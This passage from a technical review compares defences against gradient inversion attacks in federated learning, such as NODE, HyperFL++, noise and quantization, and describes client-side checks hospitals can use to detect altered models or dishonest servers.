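Here n is a random unit vector perpendicular to g. The participant sets the angle θ by choosing its cosine, α. At α = 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient.

Ren and Zhang tested NODE with three simulated participants and batches of 16. The table shows accuracy and the structural similarity (at most 1) between the original images and CI-Net's reconstructions of them. CI-Net is an attack that uses an image generator.

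| Defence | Accuracy, small photographs | Similarity | Accuracy, chest X-rays | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.41 | 89.0% | 0.96 |
| OUTPOST | 61.7% | 0.94 | 87.9% | 0.92 |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 85.1% | 0.29 | 85.0% | 0.18 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.24 | 89.8% | 0.29 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.08 | 89.3% | 0.06 |

The scores for the older defences call for caution. On a second measure of similarity, reconstructions of the small photographs scored 0.99 under Soteria, as high as with no defence, but only 0.64 under OUTPOST. NODE did well on both measures.

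Making the noise perpendicular to the gradient probably contributes little to this result. ResNet-18, the network in these tests, has about eleven million parameters, and in that many dimensions random noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient anyway. Even if the noise were ten times as long as the gradient, its component along the gradient would typically be only 0.3 per cent of the gradient's length. It matters more that the noise shrinks along with the gradient, so it does not overwhelm the small corrections late in training. Strong noise still restricts the learning rate in theory, because the convergence proof holds only up to a limit proportional to α². At α = 0.1, that limit is a hundredth of the one without noise.

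Ren and Zhang also claim that NODE has the same privacy guarantee as DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of tan θ / b, where b limits how much longer one record's gradient can be than the average gradient. This is wrong for two reasons. First, the proof uses the length of the whole noise vector as the standard deviation of each entry, which overstates the noise by a factor of about 3,300 for ResNet-18. Second, a server that knows α can calculate the length of the true gradient as α · ‖g′‖. If removing one record changes that length, the server can tell the two datasets apart with certainty, which no useful differential privacy guarantee allows.

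None of the five attacks in the tests was adapted to NODE's construction. An attacker who knew the construction could look for images whose gradients have a cosine of 0.1 with the update. An unrelated direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, so choosing the right record from a short list should be easy if the batch contains only that record. Reconstructing an unknown image would be harder, but the tests do not show how much harder.

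### HyperFL++

*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second framework, HyperFL++, which changes what participants share. Each participant has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into an answer. Another network, the hypernetwork, generates the extractor's parameters from a private list of 128 numbers. Participants send only the hypernetwork's parameters and keep the classifier and the 128 numbers to themselves.

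A hypernetwork is normally much larger than the network it generates. Guo and colleagues compress it by building each long row of parameters from two short ones. For small colour photographs, this reduces the number of parameters sent per round from 6.9 million to 84,556, compared with 106,400 for ordinary FedAvg.

With 20 participants, HyperFL++ classified 71.8 per cent of these photographs correctly, compared with 70.0 per cent for FedAvg and 52.2 per cent for the best method with differential privacy at ε = 4. Much of the gain over FedAvg probably comes from the private classifiers, because each participant had images mostly from a few categories and its classifier could specialise in them. Hospitals with different kinds of patients could benefit in the same way, but a hospital that joined later would have to train its own classifier.

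Guo and colleagues tested privacy with the 2020 attack on 50 single images from each of two collections. HyperFL++ reduced the PSNR from 16.2 to 8.3 dB on photographs and from 32.6 to 8.9 dB on handwritten characters. They did not test an attacker who knew the design, but they argue that such an attacker would fail because the server has neither the classifier nor the private numbers and would have to search for too many unknowns at once.

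The algebra of a fully connected layer gives reason to doubt this argument. The gradient of the layer's weights is the slope of the loss with respect to its outputs, multiplied by its input. The hypernetwork's outputs are the extractor's parameters, so after a single step an uncompressed hypernetwork would give the server the extractor's ordinary gradient, up to a constant factor. For a single image, the private classifier affects that gradient only through one unknown number per feature, and an attacker could try to solve for these numbers together with the image. The compression in HyperFL++ removes some of this information, but Guo and colleagues designed it to save bandwidth and do not show that it removes enough to prevent an attack.

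## How well the defences hold up in comparative tests

Most of the defences described so far did well in their designers' own tests, but several did much worse when other researchers attacked them. A hospital therefore cannot choose a defence by comparing the best figure from each paper. A few studies have tested several defences side by side, but they disagree, largely because they set up their tests differently.

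### What a fair test needs

Comparative tests should run the same attack against every defence, using the same model, data and batch size, because these choices can affect the results more than the defence does. In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) shrank the filters of a small, undefended image network from 3 × 3 to 1 × 1. That change alone raised the LPIPS score of the reconstructions from 0.004 to 0.151, meaning they looked much less like the original images. Ren and Zhang used a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make inversion easier, so their scores do not apply to an ordinary ResNet-18.

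Tests should compare defences at the same loss of accuracy, because almost any defence works if it is strong enough. A tester should choose a loss, such as two percentage points, and adjust each defence until it causes that loss. The undefended model has to be accurate to begin with, since a poor model has little accuracy to lose.

In comparative tests, the attacker should know the defence and adapt to it. The attacker should also see the same number of updates in every test, because a defence that protects the data for one round may fail over fifty rounds.

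Results should include the most exposed record as well as the average. Suppose two defences each protect a batch of 32 photographs:

| | Most exposed photograph | Each of the other 31 | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 40 dB | 10 dB | 10.9 dB |
| Defence B | 12 dB | 12 dB | 12.0 dB |

Defence A has the better average, but it allows an almost perfect reconstruction of one patient's photograph. At 40 dB, a typical pixel is off by only 1 per cent of the brightness range. Averaging the squared errors before converting them to decibels would give Defence A a score of 10.1 dB, making the exposed photograph even harder to detect from the average.

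Averages seem to understate the risk to the most vulnerable images in Du and colleagues' results, although they argue that averages are good enough for gradient inversion because images in the same batch tend to leak about equally. They count an image as exposed if its PSNR is above 18 dB and its LPIPS score is below 0.1. With batches of 20, ordinary gradient matching exposed 4 per cent of the images, but it recovered the most vulnerable image 47.5 per cent of the time. With batches of 100, an attack that used an image generator had an average LPIPS score of 0.13, which they would consider safe, but it still recovered the most vulnerable image 8.75 per cent of the time. At that rate, a hospital that sent 100 such updates would expose someone in about nine of them.

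The measure has to suit the data. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, some reconstructions of small photographs were recognisable with a structural similarity of only 0.054, while a reconstruction of a larger photograph scored 0.343 but showed no recognisable object. Counting correct words can also mislead. Du and colleagues give the example of "The cat is on the mat" reconstructed as "The cat is on the hat", which has only one wrong word but a different meaning. They also found that attacks on pictures of clocks recovered the outline but not the time. For a medical scan, a tester would have to decide whether the secret is the patient's identity, the diagnosis or the text in the corner of the image.

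### Pruning and blended images in 2021

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* compared pruning, Mixup and InstaHide on small colour photographs, using ResNet-18 and the 2020 gradient-matching attack. The attacker knew the labels and the batch's normalisation statistics (the averages and variances the network uses to rescale values between layers).

Pruning the smallest 90 per cent of gradient entries lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and left the photographs recognisable. To protect the photographs, pruning alone would have to remove an estimated 99.9 per cent of entries, which lowered accuracy by almost ten points. The best combination was 90 per cent pruning plus InstaHide with four images per blend. With batches of 32, it made the photographs almost unrecognisable and lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

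The attack also depended on knowing the exact normalisation statistics. Without them, it could not recover a recognisable copy of even a single larger photograph. The researchers concluded that participants could counter the attacks of the time with a minor loss of accuracy. However, a loss of seven percentage points would not be minor in a clinic, and the comparison did not test adding noise as a defence.

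In one test with batches of 16, reconstructed images were closer to the originals with Mixup than without a defence. The average LPIPS score, which is lower for closer matches, was 0.34 with four images per blend and 0.45 without a defence. This doesn't show that blending itself increases the leak, because the attacker had more information in the Mixup test. That attack combined updates from 20 passes through the data, and the attacker knew which images were in each blend, whereas the attack on the undefended model used a single update.

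The researchers also estimated how long an attack would take on one consumer graphics card. Recovering an image would take a quarter of an hour without a defence. With InstaHide, it would take 934 hours if the participant held 5,000 images and over five years for 50,000. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the attack on InstaHide recovers the whole dataset. Without a defence, recovering all 5,000 images in batches of 128 would take about ten hours, so InstaHide makes the attack take roughly 95 times as long, though a server with 40 such cards could still finish it in a day.

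### Attacks that use several rounds

A server in a federation of hospitals repeatedly sees updates from the same participants. In *FEDLAD*, Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2024) therefore attacked a model every 500 steps during 10,000 steps of training and averaged the LPIPS scores over the run. They used small colour photographs in batches of eight.

One of their four attacks, Multiple Updates, combines what the server learns in different rounds. It looks for a single set of images that fits all the gradients:

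minimise Σₜ distance( gradient of x′ at model wₜ , gradient received in round t ) over x′

Multiple Updates gave the best average over the whole run, 0.195, compared with 0.228 for GradInversion, a 2021 attack that works on one round at a time. It needs the participant to use the same batch repeatedly, as a small clinic does when it computes its gradient on all its records. On larger photographs, it needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre graphics card.

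Baglin and colleagues tested the defences only against GradInversion. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 hardly helped, lowering the PSNR from 20.2 to 18.9 dB. Noise of 0.01 lowered it to 7.5 dB and reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Increasing the noise to 0.1 reduced accuracy by another 1.6 points but added little protection. The 0.01 setting therefore looks like a good choice against this attack, though an attack over several rounds would probably weaken it. If the server received gradients from the same batch 20 times, each with fresh noise, averaging them would reduce noise of 0.01 to the equivalent of about 0.002.

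The tests also covered PRECODE and a defence called DCS, in which the participant searches for a substitute image that looks unlike the real one but has a similar gradient. PRECODE protected about as well as the strongest noise. The attack on it settled on a poor solution early, which cut the running time from 89 to 52 minutes. This suggests that the search got stuck, but it is weak evidence of how much information the gradient still contained. In other tests, attackers have recovered the images by ignoring PRECODE's random layers.

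The study is of limited use for choosing a defence. Its model was only 42 per cent accurate without protection, so the accuracy losses are a poor guide to how much a good model would lose. Each attack also ran for just 50 iterations, against 10,000 in the 2021 comparison, which probably explains why the 2020 attack reached only 5.8 dB with no defence in place.

GradInversion generally improved as training went on, which Baglin and colleagues attribute to shrinking gradients. Another likely reason is that the attack uses the model's normalisation statistics, which become more accurate during training. Du and colleagues found the opposite trend for the 2020 attack, whose reconstructions from one network stayed below 10 dB after about 15 of 100 rounds. Participants may still be at risk from GradInversion once the model works well.

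### Simple defences against newer attacks

Du and colleagues are the most optimistic about lightweight defences. They simulated 100 participants and compared quantization, sparsification, clipping and noise against three attacks, including the one by Yue and colleagues. Quantization gave the best trade-off between privacy and accuracy. With two bits per entry, it stopped the attacks on one 100-category photograph collection and lowered accuracy by no more than 5 per cent. Clipping failed to stop the attacks even at settings that damaged the model.

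Yue and colleagues concluded that compression gives a false sense of security. Du and colleagues, whose results contradict this, say the earlier tests did not use a practical federated setting. That explanation is not very convincing, because the target in their own test held only ten images and took one training step, whereas Yue and colleagues' participant trained on 16 photographs for five epochs.

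A more likely explanation is that the two groups use different standards for what counts as a leak. Du and colleagues call an image unrecognisable if its LPIPS score is above 0.1. In the 2021 comparison, reconstructions from undefended batches of 16 had an average score of 0.45, yet the researchers described them as visually similar to the originals. LPIPS scores depend on the neural network that computes them, so a threshold from one paper may not suit another.

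Du and colleagues treat an accuracy loss of up to 30 per cent as acceptable, but that would be too much for a hospital. They did not test an attack trained on compressed gradients, such as Learning to Invert, so their advice to rely on quantization holds only for the attacks they tested.

They also found that local steps protect participants. For batches of four photographs, the LPIPS score rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. The newer attack in *NL-SME* has worked after far more steps.

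### Large batches and an active server

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, describe an attack by a server that chooses the model's weights but leaves its architecture alone. It works in three stages:

1. The server gives every neuron in a fully connected layer the same weights but a different bias. All the neurons then compute the same weighted sum for a record, but each becomes active at a different threshold.
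2. The participant sends its gradients. If the thresholds of two neighbouring neurons are 1.0 and 1.2, and only one record has a sum between them, the two neurons respond to the same records except that one. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's isolates the record, and the usual division recovers what it fed into the layer.
3. The server works back from the layer's input to the image. It has filled the first convolutional layer with random weights and set the later ones to pass values on unchanged. It then looks for the image made of the fewest wave patterns, the building blocks of JPEG compression, that would have produced this input.

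With batches of 32, the average PSNR was above 90 dB on all five image collections, a practically perfect copy. With batches of 256, it was 37.1 dB for small photographs and 37.7 dB for pictures of skin lesions, while the best earlier attacks reached about 15 dB. Quality probably varied widely between images in the large batches. An average of 37 dB over 256 photographs could come from 77 near-perfect copies at 100 dB and 179 failures at 10 dB.

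Gong and colleagues tested five kinds of defence:

- **Quantization and sparsification** made the reconstructions worse as they became stronger, but ARES still did better than the strongest earlier attack. On the convolutional network, its PSNR was five times as high under quantization and three times as high under sparsification. Ratios of decibels are hard to interpret, because the scale is logarithmic.
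- **ATS**, the defence that alters images before training, left the attack at 86.8 dB. The attacker recovered the altered images, not the originals.
- **Noise** at a stated ε of 10 lowered the PSNR to about 20 dB. Smaller values of ε reduced accuracy substantially.
- **Secure aggregation** with ten participants left it at 53.7 dB for 320 images in total and 51.9 dB for 640.

The noise that Gong and colleagues tested was probably much weaker than their stated ε requires, the same problem as in the attack by You and colleagues, who recovered photographs at a nominal ε of 10. Gong and colleagues used Laplace noise, which can satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0. If that guarantee really held for each record, an update at ε = 10 could reveal at most about 14 bits of information about any one record, far less than it takes to reconstruct a photograph at 20 dB. A silo that clips and adds noise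 correctly should therefore be better protected than this result suggests.

In the attack on secure aggregation, the server sends each participant a model with a different small set of active filters, so the participants' gradients occupy different positions and do not mix in the sum. Participants would block this version of the attack by deriving their masks from the model they received.

ARES also has a theoretical guarantee, but it is weaker than it looks, and the experiments are much better evidence for the attack. Gong and colleagues convert a mean squared error of at most 0.25 into a PSNR of at least 54 dB. The conversion is correct for pixel values from 0 to 255, but their inputs have a variance of one. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.25 would give only 6 dB.

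### Protection and accuracy side by side

The table shows results from the four studies. Scores from different studies are not comparable because the models, attacks and batch sizes differ. A higher LPIPS or a lower PSNR means better protection. Arrows point from the score without a defence to the score with it.

| Study and test | Defence | Accuracy lost, in points | Average record | Most exposed record |
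|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*: ResNet-18, batches of 32, LPIPS | Pruning, 90% | 2.8 | 0.45 → 0.52 | 0.18 → 0.31 |
| | Pruning, 99.9% | 9.8 | 0.45 → 0.63 | 0.18 → 0.54 |
| | Mixup, four images | 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.31 |
| | InstaHide, four images | 3.3 | 0.45 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.56 |
| | InstaHide and 90% pruning | 7.3 | 0.45 → 0.73 | 0.18 → 0.65 |
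| Baglin and colleagues: small network, batches of 8, LPIPS | Noise of 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.21 → 0.27 | Not reported |
| | Noise of 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.21 → 0.62 | Not reported |
| | Noise of 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.21 → 0.65 | Not reported |
| | PRECODE | 3.3 | 0.21 → 0.62 | Not reported |
| | DCS | 6.0 | 0.21 → 0.56 | Not reported |
| Du and colleagues: ResNet-18, ten images, LPIPS | Two-bit quantization | At most 5 | Above 0.1 | Not reported |
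| Gong and colleagues: four-layer networks, batches of 32, PSNR | Noise, stated ε of 10 | Not reported | 105 → about 20 dB | Not reported |
| | ATS | Not reported | 92 → 87 dB | Not reported |

In the 2021 study, InstaHide alone protected better than pruning 99.9 per cent of gradient entries, with a third of the accuracy loss. Among the defences that Baglin and colleagues tested, adding noise of 0.01 outperformed both PRECODE and DCS. Only the 2021 study reports how well each defence protected the most exposed record. None of the four studies tested correctly calibrated record-level differential privacy.

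### The dispute over practical danger

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* argues that the danger to image models is much smaller than attack papers suggest. Wang and colleagues had raised similar doubts about the early attacks. The newer study gives an honest-but-curious server close to ideal conditions, with an update from a single image, one training step and the correct label. Of five modern networks for ordinary-sized photographs, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to its batch turned the reconstruction into noise.

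The study uses a stronger attack than most earlier ones. Many networks store running averages of their normalisation statistics and update them after each batch, usually by keeping 90 per cent of the old value and adding 10 per cent of the new one. A server that knows both stored values can undo this:

batch average = 10 · new stored value − 9 · old stored value

If the stored value rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch average was 5.0. A participant that sends its stored values after one step therefore reveals the exact statistics that were considered an unrealistic advantage in the 2021 comparison.

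A failed attack can mean that the gradient lacks the necessary information or that the search went wrong. To tell these apart, the researchers gradually blended random noise into the true image. At each stage, they checked whether a small step towards the true image improved the gradient match more than any of ten random steps of the same size. For three object-detection networks in normal training, the best random step improved the match more between 88 and 97 per cent of the time, so a search starting from noise has no useful direction to follow. The test cannot prove that a network is safe or unsafe. The attack still failed on two networks that passed the test, and the test did not distinguish between networks at full ImageNet resolution.

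Normalisation made a large difference. One version of ResNet-18 resisted leakage when it computed its normalisation statistics from the current batch, but leaked when participants trained with fixed, stored statistics. A version with the same layers in a different order leaked in normal training.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested one image per setting and left out attacks that use priors learned from other images. One such attack has reconstructed full-sized photographs from a vision transformer. They also warn against applying their conclusions to medical imaging, because the small, low-resolution networks common there resemble the ones that leaked.

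ARES seems to contradict this study, but the two describe very different situations:

| | *Practical Feasibility* | ARES | Federation of hospitals or banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the weights? | Honest training | A dishonest server | The server, but members can inspect them |
| Network | Mostly deep | Four layers, including wide fully connected ones | Either kind |
| Images per update | Usually one | Up to 256 in the main tests | Often thousands, over many local steps |
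| Data | Photographs | Images, text and sound | Scans, text and tables |

The most important difference is that ARES sets the weights to separate records, while a server that trains honestly gets whatever mixture of records the network produces. Gong and colleagues assume that participants would notice a changed architecture but not changed weights. That may be reasonable for phones, but a hospital could look for a layer in which every neuron has identical weights, which ordinary training would practically never produce. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, report that participants can detect such attacks without changing the training procedure. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that active attacks are no serious threat to practical systems once participants check the model. Neither paper shows whether its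 methods would detect ARES, which appeared later.

The network's architecture matters almost as much. ARES needs a fully connected layer that receives detailed information about the image. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the only fully connected layer comes after each feature map has been averaged to a single number, which leaves 512 numbers for an image with about 150,000 values. The attack would probably recover very little from those, but Gong and colleagues tested only small networks.

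Some assumptions that seem to give the attacker too much information are realistic when the participants are institutions such as hospitals. Du and colleagues rank what an attacker might know and treat three items as hard to obtain: the kind of data a participant holds, its training settings and its normalisation statistics. But hospitals usually agree on the training settings in advance and share them with the server. The server also knows what kind of scans they hold, and it may receive the normalisation statistics with every update. Data is harder to reconstruct from hospitals that train with large batches and many local steps.

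The dispute has affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to such methods, as long as organisations assess the specific risks.

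That project used tables of patient data, so studies of photographs are of little use in judging it. A neural network for tables often starts with a fully connected layer, so the division applies directly to the patient records. The resistance and normalisation of a deep image network would not help there. For such a model, the hospitals would need to know how many records and local steps went into each update, and whether each hospital had added enough noise.

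## Checking the model and the other participants before training

Before training, a hospital can check that the server has sent the model the members agreed on and that the other members are taking part. It can also examine its own update before sending it. If something looks wrong, the hospital can sit out the round, so the server receives no update from it to invert.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
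|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture against the agreed version | Added or rearranged layers | Altered weights | Almost none |
| Weights, for unnatural patterns | Weights set by a formula | Alterations that leave no pattern | Seconds |
| Hash of the model, compared between silos | Different models for different silos | The same altered model for everyone | One more exchange of short messages |
| Behaviour compared with the last model | Sudden jumps in losses or gradients | Possibly attacks designed to avoid such jumps | Seconds to minutes, and false alarms |
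| Gradient self-check | One record dominating the update | Many records leaking at once | A separate gradient for each record |
| Minimum participation | Rounds filled with strangers | Members who collude | Delays when members are offline |

### Architecture and weights

Some active servers insert an extra fully connected layer near the input, where the division recovers the records directly. A client can block this by defining the network in its own code and taking only the parameter values from the server. *Hear No Evil* points out that the usual loading functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow then either stop with an error or ignore the extra layer. A client that also downloads the network's definition from the server loses this protection.

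The weights are harder to check. Before the first round, members can agree on exact starting weights, such as those of a public pretrained model. After that, the weights should change every round, so a client can only look for patterns that ordinary training would not produce.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough study of whether clients can spot altered models. One group of attacks needs convolutional layers that pass the image on unchanged, so the attacker has to set about 98 per cent of the weights in a ResNet-18 by hand. A client can look for such layers by dividing the largest entry of each filter by the sum of the others, ignoring signs. This ratio is 0.125 for a filter with nine equal entries and infinite for one that only copies a pixel, because all its other entries are zero.

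Carletti and colleagues look for similar signs in fully connected layers, such as the identical rows of weights found in attacks like ARES. The client measures the average distance between rows, how many rows are linearly independent, how varied the weights are, and whether the biases rise in order or in equal steps. If 1,000 neurons with 500 inputs all have the same row of weights, only one row is independent out of a possible 500, which gives a score of 0.002. By default, the client raises an alarm when this score is below 0.8. The check took 0.16 seconds on a ResNet and 2.1 seconds on a smaller network with larger fully connected layers.

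*No More Guessing* shows how much a client risks by not testing the model before training. Its clients run no such test, and the server recovered all 2,048 records of a client's income data in 11 rounds without changing the network's architecture. The server could also confirm which reconstructions were genuine, which is usually difficult with tabular data because a wrong record can look as plausible as a right one. But the attack gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights, so a client that compared the rows of that layer's weight matrix should notice the attack in the first round.

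### Comparing hashes between silos

Participants can detect a server that sends them different models, as in the model inconsistency attack, by comparing hashes of the models they receive. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes long, that changes completely if a single parameter changes. If each of five hospitals sends its hash to the other four, they exchange 640 bytes in total per round, compared with 100 megabytes for a typical model. The test needs no thresholds and raises no false alarms as long as everyone should have exactly the same file.

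The server could replace the hashes if they passed through it unprotected, so Pasquini and colleagues suggest that participants sign them with keys the others already know. This adds a round of communication, which can sometimes be combined with the setup of secure aggregation. The earlier idea of deriving the masks from the model avoids the extra round. *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, can do this with almost no overhead by adding the model's hash to the secret used to generate each pair's mask. However, the silos cannot work out from a failed sum who received which model, so they would need to compare the hashes openly to find out.

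Other protocols include the comparison for participants who cannot communicate directly. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) sends authentication codes for the model through several intermediate servers, and users drop out if the codes differ. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees of participants verify that they hold the same model before any computation begins, and the protocol stops if they do not. None of these checks suits asynchronous training, where participants work on different versions of the model at the same time. Pasquini and colleagues call that case an open problem.

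A colluding silo can disrupt training by reporting a false hash, but it cannot hide a difference between the models that two honest silos received. The main gap is that comparing hashes does not detect a server that sends the same altered model to everyone. That attack is riskier for the server because every silo has a chance to notice it, and the round contributes little to training.

### Checking how the model changed

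To detect an altered model that everyone receives, members need to know what the new model should have been. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for silos or outside auditors to check this. Each silo publishes a commitment, a sealed value that fixes its update without revealing it. The server then publishes the new model with a proof that it combined the committed updates by the agreed rule. Producing and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale tested. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, 2025) combines a similar check with secure aggregation for models with millions of parameters.

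A member who colludes with the server can make the model harmful even if the average is computed correctly. In a plain average of five equally weighted updates, the colluder can move the result by any amount by shifting its own update five times as far. Lesaignoux and colleagues' rule makes this harder by discarding updates that point in an unusual direction.

Without such proofs, a client can compare the new model with an earlier one. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested the simplest comparison, which measures how far the weights moved. A tampered language model had moved two to three times as far as in normal rounds. The server in that test was planting a backdoor, not extracting data, and the result is weak evidence that the check would catch attacks that need smaller changes.

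Carletti and colleagues compare behaviour instead. The client keeps its own trained model from the last round it joined and runs both models on its data. At the standard setting, it refuses the new model if at least two of these are true:

- The largest loss on any record is above 10 and more than ten times the old maximum.
- More than a tenth of the records have losses far above the old average (by over three standard deviations).
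- The loss that 95 per cent of records stay below has more than tripled.
- The losses vary over 1.5 times as much as before, relative to their average.

A separate test checks for a sudden drop in the length of the records' gradients. These tests and the weight check together caught every attack in all 22 combinations of attack, dataset and federation size, including attacks that earlier checks had missed.

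False alarms, in which a client refuses an honest round, were the main problem. With 100 clients, they affected less than 1 per cent of honest rounds. With ten, the rate was usually close to zero but reached 34 per cent in one combination and 24 per cent in another. More cautious thresholds reduced both rates to about 4 per cent and still caught nearly all attacks. Small federations probably have more false alarms because one unusual client can shift an average of ten much further than an average of a hundred.

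In these tests, the server sent the altered model only to its victims and the normal one to everyone else, so ten hospitals comparing hashes of the models they received would have caught every attack without a false alarm. The behavioural checks are most useful when all members receive the same altered model or cannot compare hashes.

Comparing losses took 1.4 to 13.8 seconds per round on a data-centre graphics card, and comparing gradients took 10.5 to 18.9 seconds. Both times grow with the number of records, but a hospital could probably limit them by using a random sample. *Hear No Evil* trains the new model for five steps on 128 records and checks for abnormal changes in the layers that attackers usually target, which takes less than a second. An altered model scored about 98 billion on the paper's scale, while an unaltered one stayed below 4,000. However, the paper's main results cover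 only one attack, which a gradient self-check also catches.

### Gradient self-checks

Some altered models suppress the gradients of all but one record, so that the batch no longer hides it. The client can see this in its own gradients. For each layer, Garov and colleagues compute the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR):

D-SNR = longest gradient of any one record / sum of the lengths of all the others

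The client takes the highest ratio over all convolutional and fully connected layers. A ratio above 1 means that one record's gradient is longer than the lengths of all the others added together. If four records have gradients of length 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in some layer, the ratio is 8/2 = 4. For 32 records with equally long gradients, it is 1/31, or about 0.03.

The check requires a separate gradient for each record, which takes more computation than a single gradient for the batch. A silo that clips each record's gradient already computes these.

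Garov and colleagues tried the check on an attack of this type whose strength they could adjust. At full strength, the attack recovered a good image from 77 of 100 batches, but only 4 of those escaped detection. At the weakest setting, 8 batches leaked and 1 of those escaped detection. An attacker using this method therefore cannot avoid the check without losing most of the images.

The check detects vulnerability regardless of the server's intent, so an honest model occasionally scores high too, for instance when it has overfitted. Garov and colleagues consider that alarm justified because one record really is exposed.

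D-SNR misses attacks that expose many records at once, because then no single record dominates. *Hear No Evil* tested an attack that inserts a fully connected layer with an obvious repeating pattern in its weights. The D-SNR was close to zero both before and after the layer was added. A client therefore needs to inspect the weights as well.

### Altered models that pass inspection

Garov and colleagues also built an altered model that passed both their weight check and their gradient check. In a test on 100 batches of 128 small photographs, it gave the server a good copy of one image from each of 90 batches, and none of the successful attacks triggered an alarm. Such models also worked on batches of 512 and, somewhat less often, under secure aggregation. In 2023, the researchers saw no clear way to detect them.

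Two years later, Carletti and colleagues detected this attack every time by comparing the model's behaviour with the previous model's. None of the attacks they tested had been adapted to their checks, so perfect detection of known attacks does not show how well the checks would work against new ones. They note that a future attacker would have to make the altered model behave consistently with the previous one to evade detection.

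*Hear No Evil* is more confident and argues that no attack can be both highly effective and hard to detect in realistic training. Garov and colleagues' attack relies on batch normalisation, which many newer networks no longer use, and several local training steps tend to overwrite the server's changes. Avoiding batch normalisation is useful but not enough for a hospital, because by the paper's own calculation a server could still single out one record in about 37 per cent of batches. The hospital would also need several local steps or some other defence.

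Noise is the natural fallback because it does not depend on the client detecting an attack. Garov and colleagues report that differential privacy was not effective enough against their attack. But the limit on what a noisy update can reveal about one record also holds when the model has been altered, so they probably used too little noise for a strong record-level guarantee.

### Refusing rounds with too few known participants

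Under secure aggregation or distributed noise, a silo's protection depends on who else contributes to the sum, so it can refuse to send anything until enough members have confirmed that they are taking part. It cannot rely on the server's count, because the server can invent fake participants. Each member should instead sign a message containing its name, the round number and the hash of its model, which the others check with a public key they received directly from that member. The members can use these messages both to compare hashes and to count participants.

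The rule does not detect members who collude with the server, so the minimum should allow for the number who might plausibly do so.

Changes in who takes part can also reveal a client's update. Suppose five hospitals take part in one round and four of them in the next, and neither the model nor their gradients have changed much. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives roughly the missing hospital's update. Shi and colleagues describe an attack from 2021 that uses records of who took part in which rounds to separate individual updates. These records don't help if every client takes part in every round.

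Requiring every member to take part is safest, but then one offline member stops the round. If five hospitals are each independently available 95 per cent of the time, all five are available in 77 per cent of rounds, and at least four are available in 98 per cent.

Refusing a round can also protect others. In the crudest version of the model inconsistency attack, every participant except the target computes a gradient of zero. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a participant who gets a zero gradient should not join the secure aggregation. Too few participants then remain for the server to remove the masks, so the target is safe even though it noticed nothing. This defence fails against the subtler version, which suppresses the gradients of only a couple of parameters, because gradients often contain some zeros in honest training.

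### Why silos can check more than phones

Hospitals that have exchanged keys in person can compare hashes over a connection the server does not control, but phones cannot. Hospitals also always have a recent model to compare against, whereas a phone's may be many rounds old. Carletti and colleagues found that their checks still separated honest from altered models well when only 30 per cent of clients joined each round, but phones usually take part far less often than that.

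Silos also have staff who can investigate an alarm. In Carletti and colleagues' procedure for suspicious weights, the client stops training and notifies the server, which makes little sense when the server is the suspect. A hospital can instead ask the other members whether they see the same thing. That makes a false-alarm rate of a few per cent tolerable, whereas a phone owner would soon ignore the warnings or switch them off.

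### What inspection cannot stop

None of these checks can expose an honest-but-curious server, which sends everyone the correct model and runs attacks such as TIGER on its own computers. Proofs of correct averaging don't help either, because the server in Lesaignoux and colleagues' system still receives every update in readable form. A hospital would need something like remote proof of which program the server runs to learn what happens to the updates afterwards. Inspection is still worth doing because it can force a server to give up its most powerful attacks or risk discovery.

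The gradient self-check helps a little against a server that only reads, because a batch dominated by one record is exposed whether or not anyone altered the model. But a low score does not mean a batch is safe. Eight short texts with equally long gradients would score only 0.14, yet TIGER can recover most of the batch if the participant adds no noise.

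## Encryption and verified hardware as substitutes for trust

Homomorphic encryption prevents a server from reading the updates it receives, which inspecting the model does not. The server can add up the encrypted updates but cannot decrypt them. With trusted hardware, the server processes readable data in a sealed part of a processor that the server's operator cannot look into. Both methods should allow better accuracy than noise added by each client, because the noise then only has to protect the combined update.

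| Approach | Whom participants still have to trust | What is left for each participant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the whole update | Whoever can decrypt | Guard its key, check what it decrypts, add noise to protect the sum |
| Encrypting part of the update | Whoever can decrypt | All of the above, and protect the readable part |
| Training locally and sending updates to trusted hardware | The chip maker and whoever can touch the machine | Verify the program before every upload, and have someone read its code |
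| Uploading encrypted records to trusted hardware | The chip maker and whoever can touch the machine | All of the above, and establish that the records may leave at all |

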